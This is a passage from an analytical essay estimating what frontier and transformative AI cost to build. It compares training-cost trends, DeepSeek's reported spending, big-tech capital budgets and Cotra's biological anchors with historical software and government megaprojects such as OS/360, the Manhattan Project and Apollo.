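The price of using a model of given quality has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token fell more than 10-fold between April 2023 and March 2025. Prices depend on competition and profit margins as well as on technology. *Price of Progress*, another paper by Gundlach and others that Scher discusses, estimates that the cost of achieving a given benchmark result fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold a year after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware.

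A model that is cheaper to train can be more expensive to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it costs about the same per token and writes many more tokens per answer, so its answers cost more. Part of the training saving in Scher's estimate also comes with a higher cost of use, because he used each reasoning model's score at its highest reasoning effort.

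### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, became the best-known example of cheap training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training used 96 per cent of those hours and took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips.

The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million by applying standard formulas to V3's size and data. The model was cheap to train partly because its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which makes each operation faster but doesn't reduce the number of operations. According to Epoch AI, V3 took a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best open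 model.

DeepSeek states that the $5.576 million excludes its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure is based on an assumed rental price for the chips, so it also excludes the cost of buying the cluster, which would be about $60 million at the $30,000 per installed chip used in the earlier example. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of training the R1-series model used to teach V3 reasoning. It includes only 5,000 chip-hours, or about $10,000, for post-training.

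The later figure for R1 is even smaller, at 294,000 dollars. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 198 hours on 512 H800 chips for a first version called R1-Zero, about 80 hours on the same chips for R1 itself, and 5,000 chip-hours to make training examples. At two dollars per chip-hour, these three items account for the whole figure, so it excludes both the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with other chips and the base model, which Scientific American puts at about 6 million dollars.

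OpenAI researchers suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from their models. DeepSeek told its paper's reviewers that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI, although its base model had learned from web pages that include some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, couldn't rule out copying, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the published method was probably good enough without it.

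*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists well over 100 authors. The names are in alphabetical order, but the order restarts after the first 18, which suggests a core group of 18. As with GPT-4, the full list probably overstates the number of full-time staff.

Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Applying the multiples of 4.4 to 10.4 that Denain and Wu found at other companies would put DeepSeek's development compute for V3 at roughly 25 to 58 million dollars. An estimate of several hundred million would have to include much more, such as chips that DeepSeek also used for other work.

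DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train, but its cost was close to the trend. GPT-4's final training run cost roughly 80 million dollars at rental prices, assuming renting costs twice the amortised figure of 40 million. V3 cost about a fourteenth as much 21 months later, and in DeepSeek's tests it was comparable to GPT-4o, GPT-4's stronger successor. That is a fall of about 4.6-fold a year in dollars, or about 3.3-fold after allowing for cheaper chips. Given the uncertainty in GPT-4's cost alone, the fall in dollars could be anywhere from 2-fold to 10-fold a year.

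### Cheap models and the open-weight lag

By early 2026, several developers had published how many chip-hours their models took. The table values each chip-hour at two dollars, although the chips differ.

| Model | Training covered | Chip-hours | Cost in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | From scratch | About 6 million | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | From scratch | 2.8 million | 5.6 |
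| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI's open-weight model | 2.1 million | 4.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | From scratch | 1.4 million | 2.75 |
| MiniMax-M1 | Reinforcement learning stage only | 0.26 million | 0.5 |
| Llama-SEA-LION-70B | Further training of Llama | 0.076 million | 0.15 |

A few million dollars pays for the final run of a competent model, roughly a hundredth of the estimated 390 million dollars for GPT-4.5. The developer still has to find the right settings. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one search for the best learning rate, which sets how much a model changes after each mistake. The search used 1,024 GPUs for 36 hours and cost about 74,000 dollars. The 2.75 million dollars for Olmo 3 covers training with the best recipe the team already had, but no major new research.

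Someone who only wants to use a capability may not need to train a model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In 2025, it had found that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

This short lag does not show that small budgets are catching up, because the strongest open models come from companies that can spend far more than a small team. MiniMax, for example, used $141 million of research compute in a year. Over four months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.4 if it falls 3-fold a year, and by less than 4 even if it falls 60-fold a year. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would therefore normally be much more than four months behind.

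### Why falling costs don't put a small team first

If costs keep falling, a small group could well build transformative AI eventually. It doesn't follow that the group would be the first to do so, because larger developers use the same improvements and spend more.

Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run and a small team has $1 million. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3-fold a year, the team can match the leader's original model after 4.2 years. If the leader's spending meanwhile grows 2.4-fold a year, as the cost of frontier runs did from 2016 to 2023, the leader will by then be spending about $3.9 billion on a run, which is 3,900 times the team's budget, up from 100 times. Better methods don't narrow this gap because they make both the leader and the team more efficient.

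The team may actually be in a worse position. If gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the leader benefits more from the same methods. Part of the fast catch-up rate also comes from copying, which doesn't help a team that wants to be first.

The inference works much better for a fixed dangerous capability. Suppose a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon first costs 100 million dollars to train. The skill required doesn't rise as the frontier advances, so if costs fall 16-fold a year, training such a model costs one million dollars in under two years. If someone releases the weights, the novice pays only to use the model, which may cost very little. Scher mentions a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about 24 dollars each. Defenders would also have better models by then, but a limit on the size of training runs would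 give only a few years of protection.

### A method that large developers miss

A small team could still come first with a method that large developers don't have. If the team has a hundredth of the leader's budget, its method has to be about 100 times as efficient as the leader's. The whole field takes 4.2 years to gain that much if efficiency rises 3-fold a year, or 1.7 years if it rises 16-fold a year.

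The switch from LSTMs to Transformers may have produced a gain that large, but only at a scale most small teams can't afford. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. They get the factor of 352 only by extrapolating to the much larger runs of 2023. A team testing a similar invention on a few chips would see a good result, but not evidence that it could beat a company with 100 times the money. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an Epoch AI article by a member of a University of Chicago group, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

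Large developers could miss such a method for the same reason. They also test ideas on small models first, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may do worse at small scale but better at large scale. A company that tested one of these on a small model would drop it, and a small team that kept working on it might have no competition for years. But to find out whether it worked, the team would have to persuade investors to fund a large training run despite disappointing results from small ones.

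## Comparison with large software and scientific projects

A small team that hopes to beat a much larger organisation relies on the old belief that a few excellent programmers can do the work of hundreds of ordinary ones. In the 1960s, Fred Brooks helped manage the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers and one of the largest programming projects anyone had attempted. He agreed that small teams write better software, but calculated that a team of ten would have needed about a decade to write OS/360.

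### Brooks's law

Managers measure jobs in person-months, Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), and so come to treat people and months as interchangeable. Twelve people can do a twelve-month job in one month only if they can divide it up and never need to talk to each other, as cotton pickers can. Programmers have to make their parts fit together. If each of *n* people must coordinate with each of the others, the number of links between them is:

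$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Three people can form 3 pairwise links, ten can form 45, and a thousand can form 499,500. A company with Anthropic's 5,300 employees could have about 14 million. These figures are upper limits, because companies appoint managers and divide staff into teams so that most of these links never form.

New staff also need training. In one of Brooks's examples, three programmers have four months for a job of 12 person-months, but the first quarter takes them two months instead of one. With nine person-months of work and two months left, their manager hires two more people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, after which the five have one month to do at least seven person-months of work. They also still have to divide the job up again and do extra testing. Brooks summed this up as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", and admitted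 that he was oversimplifying outrageously. The rule applies less to a company that hires people well before it needs them.

Brooks put the work on OS/360 from 1963 to 1966 at about 5,000 person-years, with more than 1,000 people at the peak, including clerks and machine operators. He estimated that ten programmers would need about ten years to do the same work. This estimate is generous to small teams, because it assumes that each programmer is seven times as productive as a mediocre one and gains another factor of seven from spending so little time coordinating (5,000 / (10 × 7 × 7) ≈ 10). Brooks doubted that anyone would still want the product after ten years. An AI team would have even more reason to worry about this, since the Transformer had not yet been invented in 2016.

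AI agents weaken one part of Brooks's argument, because a company can start another copy of an agent without taking an engineer off the job for a month to train it, although the copy still needs instructions. Agents may also suit an arrangement Brooks took from the programmer Harlan Mills, in which one "surgeon" designs and writes the program while the rest of the team supports them. An engineer who directs a hundred agents works in much the same way and keeps the design in one person's mind. But someone still has to make the agents' work fit together, and checking code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

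### "No Silver Bullet"

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, predicted that no single development in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He divided their work into two parts. The essential part is deciding exactly what the program should do and how its pieces fit together. The accidental part is expressing those decisions in a programming language and getting them to run on a particular machine. By Amdahl's law, eliminating the accidental part would bring a tenfold gain only if it took up at least nine-tenths of the work. Brooks thought earlier inventions, such as high-level programming languages, had already reduced it to well below that share.

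Brooks considered whether AI could be the exception and decided it could not, though he was writing about the AI of 1986, much of which consisted of rules taken from human experts. In the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, with a year of the decade left, he thought his prediction would hold.

AI agents have since passed the tenfold mark in lines of code, though Anthropic's 45-fold increase has not brought a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Brooks's distinction fits this gap, because agents have helped most with the accidental part. The agents that ported Bun, for example, did not have to decide what Bun should do. The distinction may not hold for much longer. Brooks explained why design is hard for people, but his reasons do not rule out a machine doing it.

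### The cost of three operating systems

According to IBM's own history of System/360, the company expected to spend $30 million to $40 million on software and spent $500 million. History of Computer Communications' *The IBM System/360 and the Third Generation of Computing* gives a higher initial estimate of $125 million, from the internal task force that recommended the project. IBM therefore spent between 4 and 17 times its initial estimate, depending on which figure is used. A stable release of the operating system was not ready until 1968.

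The $500 million figure seems too high for Brooks's 5,000 person-years of work. It comes to $100,000 per person-year, while Brooks wrote of programmers earning $10,000 to $20,000 a year at the time. The figure presumably includes computer time and the other operating systems that IBM wrote for its smaller machines.

About 1,400 developers and 1,700 testers worked on Windows 2000, according to Mark Lucovsky, a senior Microsoft engineer. The system had about 29 million lines of code. Its predecessor, Windows NT 4.0, had about 1,500 developers and testers in total. If the team grew steadily over the three and a half years between the two releases, and each person cost $135,000 a year including overheads, Windows 2000 cost an estimated $1.1 billion.

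Nobody paid for Linux as a single project, so estimates of its cost come from a formula. The best-known formula is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. Kansas State University's *Software Project Management* explains the terms of a formula of this kind, which in its basic form is:

$$E = C \times \text{KDSI}^{\,k}$$

*E* is effort in person-months, KDSI is the finished program's length in thousands of lines of source code, and *C* and *k* are constants that Boehm fitted to past projects. For small teams doing a familiar kind of work, *C* is 2.4 and *k* is 1.05. For software under the tightest constraints, they are 3.6 and 1.20. Because *k* is above 1, a program twice as long takes more than twice the effort, as one would expect from Brooks's account of coordination.

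In 2001 the programmer David Wheeler applied the easier version to Red Hat Linux 7.1, a package of the Linux kernel and the many programs people use with it. He counted about 30 million lines of code and estimated that they represented about 8,000 person-years of work. At $135,000 per person-year, rewriting it would have cost about $1.1 billion.

| System | Lines of code | People | Cost at the time |
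|---|---|---|---|
| OS/360 | 1 million at first, later 10 million | Over 1,000 at peak, about 5,000 person-years | 500 million dollars, for all System/360 software |
| Windows 2000 | About 29 million | About 3,100 developers and testers | About 1.1 billion dollars, estimated from staff |
| Red Hat Linux 7.1 | About 30 million | About 8,000 person-years, estimated from code | About 1.1 billion dollars, estimated from code |

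COCOMO greatly underestimates the work that went into OS/360. For a million lines of code, its constants for easier projects give about 280 person-years and those for harder projects about 1,200, compared with the 5,000 that Brooks reported. Productivity also varied within the project. *The Mythical Man-Month* says that programmers working on OS/360's control programs produced 600 to 800 tested instructions a year each, while those writing its language translators produced 2,000 to 3,000. An estimate based on lines of code could easily be wrong by a factor of three or four.

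None of the largest software projects of the last century cost much more than $5 billion in today's money, which is about what OpenAI spent on development compute in 2024. Frontier AI already costs more than those projects did, and most of the difference is spent on chips.

### Why code is a poor measure of a trained model

If AGI needs only a few tens of thousands of lines of code, as Carmack thinks, it would be a very small project by COCOMO's estimate. For 30,000 lines, COCOMO's constants for easier projects give about seven person-years, or a little under a million dollars at Wheeler's rates. This is a reasonable estimate for coding and testing a program whose design is already known, but it doesn't include finding the design or training the system.

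A trained model's abilities lie in its weights, not its code. A developer can use almost the same code to train a network ten times as large on ten times as much data, and get a far more capable model. The length of the code is therefore largely unrelated to what a neural network can do, whereas in conventional software the two are at least loosely related, because a new ability usually requires new code.

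The software around the model can still be measured in lines of code. A frontier developer needs programs that collect and filter data, divide a training run among thousands of chips, restart it when some of them fail, and deliver the finished model to customers. Brooks's remarks about coordination apply to this software as they do to any other. A small team can get much of it free. Most AI clusters, for example, run on Linux, which would cost a billion dollars or more to rewrite. In 1986 Brooks advised people not to build what they could buy, and a team of ten can now follow that advice for nearly everything except its own experiments and the chips to run them on.

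### Programmes that aimed at AI directly

Governments and companies have funded several large efforts to build machine intelligence, or something close to it, and none of them succeeded.

Cyc, Douglas Lenat's database of common-sense facts, took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years over four decades, according to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project. Lenat hoped that once it held enough knowledge, it could learn the rest by reading. Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build parallel computers that would reason by formal logic, converse and translate. *The New York Times* reported in 1992 that the project had spent more than $400 million without meeting many of its goals.

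DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 paper by Levin and Maas, describes it as a pursuit of what people now call AGI, at about $100 million a year. The European Union made the Human Brain Project one of its largest research programmes. The project's first director, Henry Markram, had said that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. *Nature* put the project's cost at about 600 million euros when it ended in 2023.

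| Programme | Years | Budget | Staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | From 1984 | About 200 million dollars | About 50 on average | About 30 million hand-entered facts and rules, with some commercial uses |
| Fifth Generation | 1982 to 1992 | Over 400 million dollars | About 100 researchers at its central institute | Working parallel computers that industry did not adopt |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983 to 1993 | About 1 billion dollars | Spread over many contractors | Better hardware and some useful military software, but no general machine intelligence |
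| Human Brain Project | 2013 to 2023 | About 600 million euros | About 500 scientists | Brain atlases and shared research tools, but no simulation of a whole human brain |

Levin and Maas explain such failures by a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. They argue that if the US government had spent 40 per cent of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody could have said what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into definite tasks, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, and money could speed up each of them. Levin and Maas call this stage a "runway" and think DARPA wrongly believed in 1983 that it was on one.

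The leaders of all four programmes had a method, and in most cases a detailed plan, but they had no good evidence that more money would bring more of the ability they wanted. Lenat could count the facts in Cyc, but he couldn't tell from the count how close the system was to learning by itself. Today's developers are better placed, since they can use scaling laws to predict roughly how much a larger run will lower a model's loss. But they can't tell from those laws how low the loss must be for a model to transform an economy, so they can't be sure that more money will bring the ability they want either.

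The failures are weaker evidence about method than they first appear, because the right method would also have failed on the computers of the time. The larger Transformer translation model of 2017 took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, could do at most 1.9 billion operations a second, so it would have needed about 380 years. DARPA's whole budget for the initiative would have bought fewer than a hundred Cray-2s, which together would have taken around four years to train the model. The Human Brain Project ran during the deep-learning boom, so slow computers don't explain its failure.

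### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and two scientific projects

People who expect a government to build AGI usually think of the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion and Apollo at $98 billion, in 2008 dollars. Levin and Maas give average yearly costs of $400 million for the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, and $475 million for building the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The costs below are rough conversions of these figures to 2026 prices.

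| Project | Years | Total cost in today's dollars | Peak share of GDP | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 to 1946 | About 33 billion | 0.4% | About 130,000 at peak |
| Apollo | 1960 to 1973 | About 150 billion | 0.4% | About 400,000 at peak |
| Human Genome Project | 1990 to 2003 | About 6.5 billion | Under 0.01% | About 2,800 researchers in total |
| Large Hadron Collider | 1998 to 2008 | About 5 to 7 billion | Under 0.01% of the funding countries' GDP | Over 10,000 scientists and engineers in total |

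Official histories and the organisations themselves usually give these staff figures, which cover different groups of workers. The figures for the bomb and the Moon landings include construction workers, factory staff and contractors, while those for the two scientific projects cover mostly researchers, many of whom worked on them only part-time.

Anthropic's operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026 were $34.5 billion, slightly more than the whole cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak of 130,000. The Manhattan Project's total included the people who built and ran its factories, whereas Anthropic gets its chips and data centres largely from other companies. Anthropic also spent part of its money on serving customers.

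The Manhattan Project went over budget about as badly as IBM's software. According to the Congressional Research Service, the project's managers first expected to spend about $148 million by 1944, but the final cost was $2.2 billion, nearly 15 times as much. The project still succeeded because the War Department could ask congressional leaders for more money, and they asked few questions. A private company whose costs grew 15-fold would have to persuade its investors to keep funding it at every stage.

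The race to sequence the human genome is the best example of a smaller competitor matching a large project. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter founded a company, Celera, which used a faster sequencing method and produced a draft of the genome at about the same time as the public Human Genome Project, for roughly $300 million. Celera also used the data that the public project was releasing. Its budget was therefore the cost of catching up with a project that published its data, much like the budget of an AI company that learns from published models.

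### Epoch AI's "AI Manhattan Project"

Someone who wants to know what a government could do with the Manhattan Project's share of today's economy can work it out from the price of chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, did this for Epoch AI in July 2025, after a commission that advises Congress had recommended such a project. They note that 0.4 per cent of US GDP came to $122 billion a year. For a larger version they used 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion, which they give as the peak share of NASA's whole budget in the Apollo years. (The Congressional Research Service's figures imply about 0.6 per cent for NASA as a whole, so the two may define its budget differently.)

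Suppose the government spends $244 billion a year for three years and then uses all the chips for one training run of 100 days. Berg and Ho's calculation has these steps:

1. Four-fifths of the money buys hardware.
2. An H100 supplies 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a second for each dollar of its price, and this improves by a factor of 1.3 a year. Over three years, the money therefore buys as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69, or 3.99, years of spending at the first year's prices.
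3. The run lasts 8.64 million seconds, and the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed.
4. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the speed.

Multiplying these together gives:

$$0.8 \times 3.99 \times (2.44 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}\ \text{FLOP}$$

They also made a second estimate by extending the trend in Nvidia's revenue and assuming that the project took over most of the AI chips in the United States. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which they say would provide about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the compute they give for GPT-4, and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

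The headline figure depends on the larger budget. A project on the true scale of the Manhattan Project, at 0.4 per cent of GDP, would reach only about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the first route, about a third of the headline figure. Much of the gain comes from pooling chips. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's existing AI compute under one organisation would make the largest project four to five times as big without any new spending.

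They expected electricity to be less of an obstacle than chips. They estimated that the run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and noted that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. Their estimate looks low, because they seem to have assumed that chips working at 40 per cent of their peak speed draw only 40 per cent of their maximum power. If the chips drew 75 per cent, as Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPUs, the run would need about 14 gigawatts, more than the new gas plants could supply.

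Berg and Ho themselves raise other doubts. A government might start such a project because of a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, and then be unable to get the chips. Buying on this scale would also push up prices. More money also can't do much to shorten the sequence of smaller runs that developers use to find faults before a very large one. They suggest this may be one reason GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff time than OpenAI expected.

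### The spending of four companies

The sums in the national-project calculation no longer look extraordinary. After reporting their first results of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a range of $720 billion to $740 billion as of the end of October.

| Company | Capital spending expected for 2026, in billions of dollars |
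|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 |
| Alphabet | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 170 |
| Meta | 135 to 145 |
| Total | 720 to 740 |

The four companies expect to spend as much in one year as Berg and Ho's larger hypothetical national project would cost over three years, $732 billion. Their total for the year is a little over 2 per cent of US GDP, more than five times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. By Berg and Ho's formula, it would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP, if the companies bought them all for that purpose.

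Four rival companies spend this money separately, each building its own data centres and testing many of the same ideas, so nobody will put the total into that run. Much of the capacity serves customers of finished models or has nothing to do with frontier AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and Meta's chips also select posts and advertisements. Cloud companies rent capacity to thousands of businesses, including rival AI developers.

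OpenAI's commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 is a better measure of what one developer can direct. That is about 40 per cent of what the Manhattan Project's share of the economy would amount to today, and some of it has to go to serving customers. A single AI developer therefore has more money in real terms than the Manhattan Project had, but a smaller share of the country's resources.

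### Where the comparison breaks down

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) argues that the bomb project was mainly engineering. Physicists had discovered the neutron and worked out the principles of fission before it began, so the managers knew what they had to make and only had to find out how. Nobody understands intelligence as well as those physicists understood fission. People also don't agree on what would count as AGI, whereas everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded after the first test explosion.

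The strongest objection to using the Manhattan Project as a guide to the cost of transformative AI is that the target is harder to price. An engineer can estimate the price of a known amount of plutonium, but a developer aiming for a certain economic effect has nothing comparable to measure. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, add that AGI, unlike a bomb, would be useful in countless fields, and that the country that applies it most widely will gain more than one that merely invents it. If they are right, much of the cost of transforming an economy comes after the system exists and is not included in any research project's budget.

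Martin and Halina's argument about money was less successful. They thought that only a wealthy state, probably at war, could concentrate so much money on one technical project. Levin and Maas agreed a year later. They defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one beyond the reach of private companies, with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. No AI laboratory then had even a few billion dollars a year, which they took as a sign that the field was not ready. Investors have since supplied far more than that, so the field now looks ready by the same test. But the test assumed that companies would spend such sums only if they saw a clear path to AGI, and companies can also make money from models that fall well short of it.

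The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal energy research, which cost $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo. It attributes the energy programmes' poorer reputation partly to their several conflicting goals and partly to the need to sell the results on a market, whereas the government was the customer for bombs and Moon rockets. AI resembles energy research on both points, but AI developers found paying customers early. The Manhattan Project had no revenue, whereas Anthropic's revenue nearly covered its operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026.

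IBM's System/360 is a closer precedent than any of the government projects. Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360* says that System/360 cost twice IBM's 1962 revenue of $2.5 billion. Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM, called it the largest privately financed commercial project ever undertaken. By his account, IBM spent about $750 million on engineering and another $4.5 billion on factories, equipment and the computers it rented to customers. About six-sevenths of the money therefore went on making and supplying the machines, which is roughly what the four companies' capital spending is for.

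Costs were far above IBM's plans, and the company almost ran out of money before System/360 paid off. In the spring of 1966, it was in danger of missing its payroll for the first time, and it unexpectedly sold another $370 million of shares. Rental income and new shares covered the costs. By the end of that year, System/360 had brought in more than $4 billion of revenue and $1 billion of profit before tax.

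The large technology companies are also approaching the limit of what their businesses can fund. The Turkish finance site hisse.net reports in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* that the four invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost all of the $498 billion in cash that their operations produced. (Fitzgerald's total for the same months is over $515 billion, probably because he counts some leased equipment.) A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*, reports that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than they took in, and that the companies' shares lost nearly $900 billion in value after the results.

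Private funding allows projects larger than the Manhattan Project, but under different conditions. Congressional leaders approved the money for the bomb while knowing almost nothing about the project, whereas shareholders see a company's accounts every three months. Shareholders can keep paying for decades if customers keep buying, but they can also withdraw their support while a data centre that a developer was relying on for its next training run is only half built.

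## Estimates of what transformative AI would cost

Because transformative AI has no specification, forecasters have estimated the compute needed to train it, often by comparison with the human brain, and converted that into money. Their estimates for a single training run range from less than developers have already spent to more than the world economy produces in a year.

### The general method

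Let *F* be the compute that training would take with the methods of some starting year. *A* is the factor by which better algorithms have cut that requirement by year *t*, and *D* is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys in that year. The cost of the run is then:

$$\text{Cost}(t) = \frac{F}{A(t) \times D(t)}$$

The run becomes affordable in the first year when this cost falls below *W*(*t*), the most that anyone would spend on one run.

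Suppose training a system takes 10²⁸ FLOP. A chip that rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second provides about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so the training run would cost about $14 billion. If, within a year, algorithms became 3 times as efficient and chips provided 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, training the same system would cost about $3.3 billion.

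This covers only the final training run. OpenAI's development compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final runs, so a $14 billion run could imply a research budget of $140 billion. The method also treats compute as the main obstacle, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes in explaining the best-known estimate. If the main obstacle is a missing idea, as Carmack believes, the cost of compute may be the wrong thing to estimate.

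### Cotra's biological anchors

That best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report she wrote at Open Philanthropy. By transformative AI she meant software that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast, according to AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with her. She estimated the compute it would need from six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors:

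- The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does while growing up. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, 30 years come to about 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The three neural network anchors assume a model that runs on roughly as much compute as a brain and learns in the way that existing networks do. They differ in how long the model must wait for feedback.
- The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
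- The evolution anchor is the computation that all animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution. Cotra's central figure was about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

GPT-4 used more compute than the unadjusted lifetime anchor without transforming the economy. Cotra had already marked down the low end of her range, and she put the most weight on the neural network anchors. For these she calculated training compute as follows:

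$$\text{Training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the compute the model uses in a "subjective second", which is the time it takes to process as much experience as a person would in one second. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶ FLOP. *P* is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and *K* and α are constants that convert parameters into the number of training examples needed. *H* is the effective horizon, the amount of experience the model needs before it gets one useful signal about how well it is doing. A model that predicts the next word gets a signal almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might not get one for years.

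The central estimates run from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the lower figure equals about 32 million years of experience, and the higher one is ten million times that. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought short-horizon training could automate a good deal of work, such as customer service and routine programming, but that a transformative system might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting many years.

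Combining all this, Ajeya Cotra gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

### Her spending path and what developers have spent

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she assumed this cost would double every two years until 2040, then grow more slowly until it reached a cap of 1 per cent of the largest national economy's GDP, and after that grow with that economy at about 3 per cent a year. The post argues that $1 billion was too high for 2025. It also argues that her assumption that developers would see a clear reward for building a transformative model is closer to a best case than a typical one.

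The table compares her path with the trend that Cottier and colleagues found for amortised costs, extended from GPT-4's $40 million.

| Start of year | Cotra's assumed largest run | Trend of 2.4-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 2027 | $2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2030 | $6 billion | $15 billion |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $1,200 billion |

The objection about 2025 was right. GPT-4.5 probably cost about $390 million at rental prices, well under half of what Cotra expected. But spending has grown faster than the rate she assumed for the years after 2025, and it will overtake her projection in early 2028 if the trend continues. The trend can't last very long after that, because it would bring spending to about $300 billion, or one per cent of US GDP, in 2033.

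Cotra's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, draws on John Crox's comparison of forecasts with later data. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 3. She also made smaller underestimates. Overall, she expected "effective compute" (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic gains) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 700.

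She relied mainly on one study, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

### Cotra's revision and Davidson's model

In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* raised her probability of transformative AI to 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her reasons included that AI had progressed surprisingly fast, that short-horizon training looked more promising, and that she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. Lowering the bar reduces the estimated cost even if the technology stays the same.

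In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which spending depends on AI progress instead of following a fixed path. In the model, AI that can do some tasks earns money, so companies invest more in chips and larger training runs. The AI also does part of the research on better chips and algorithms. As a result, *W*, *A* and *D* in the formula above all start to grow faster before any system can do every task. Davidson's central estimate was about three years from AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

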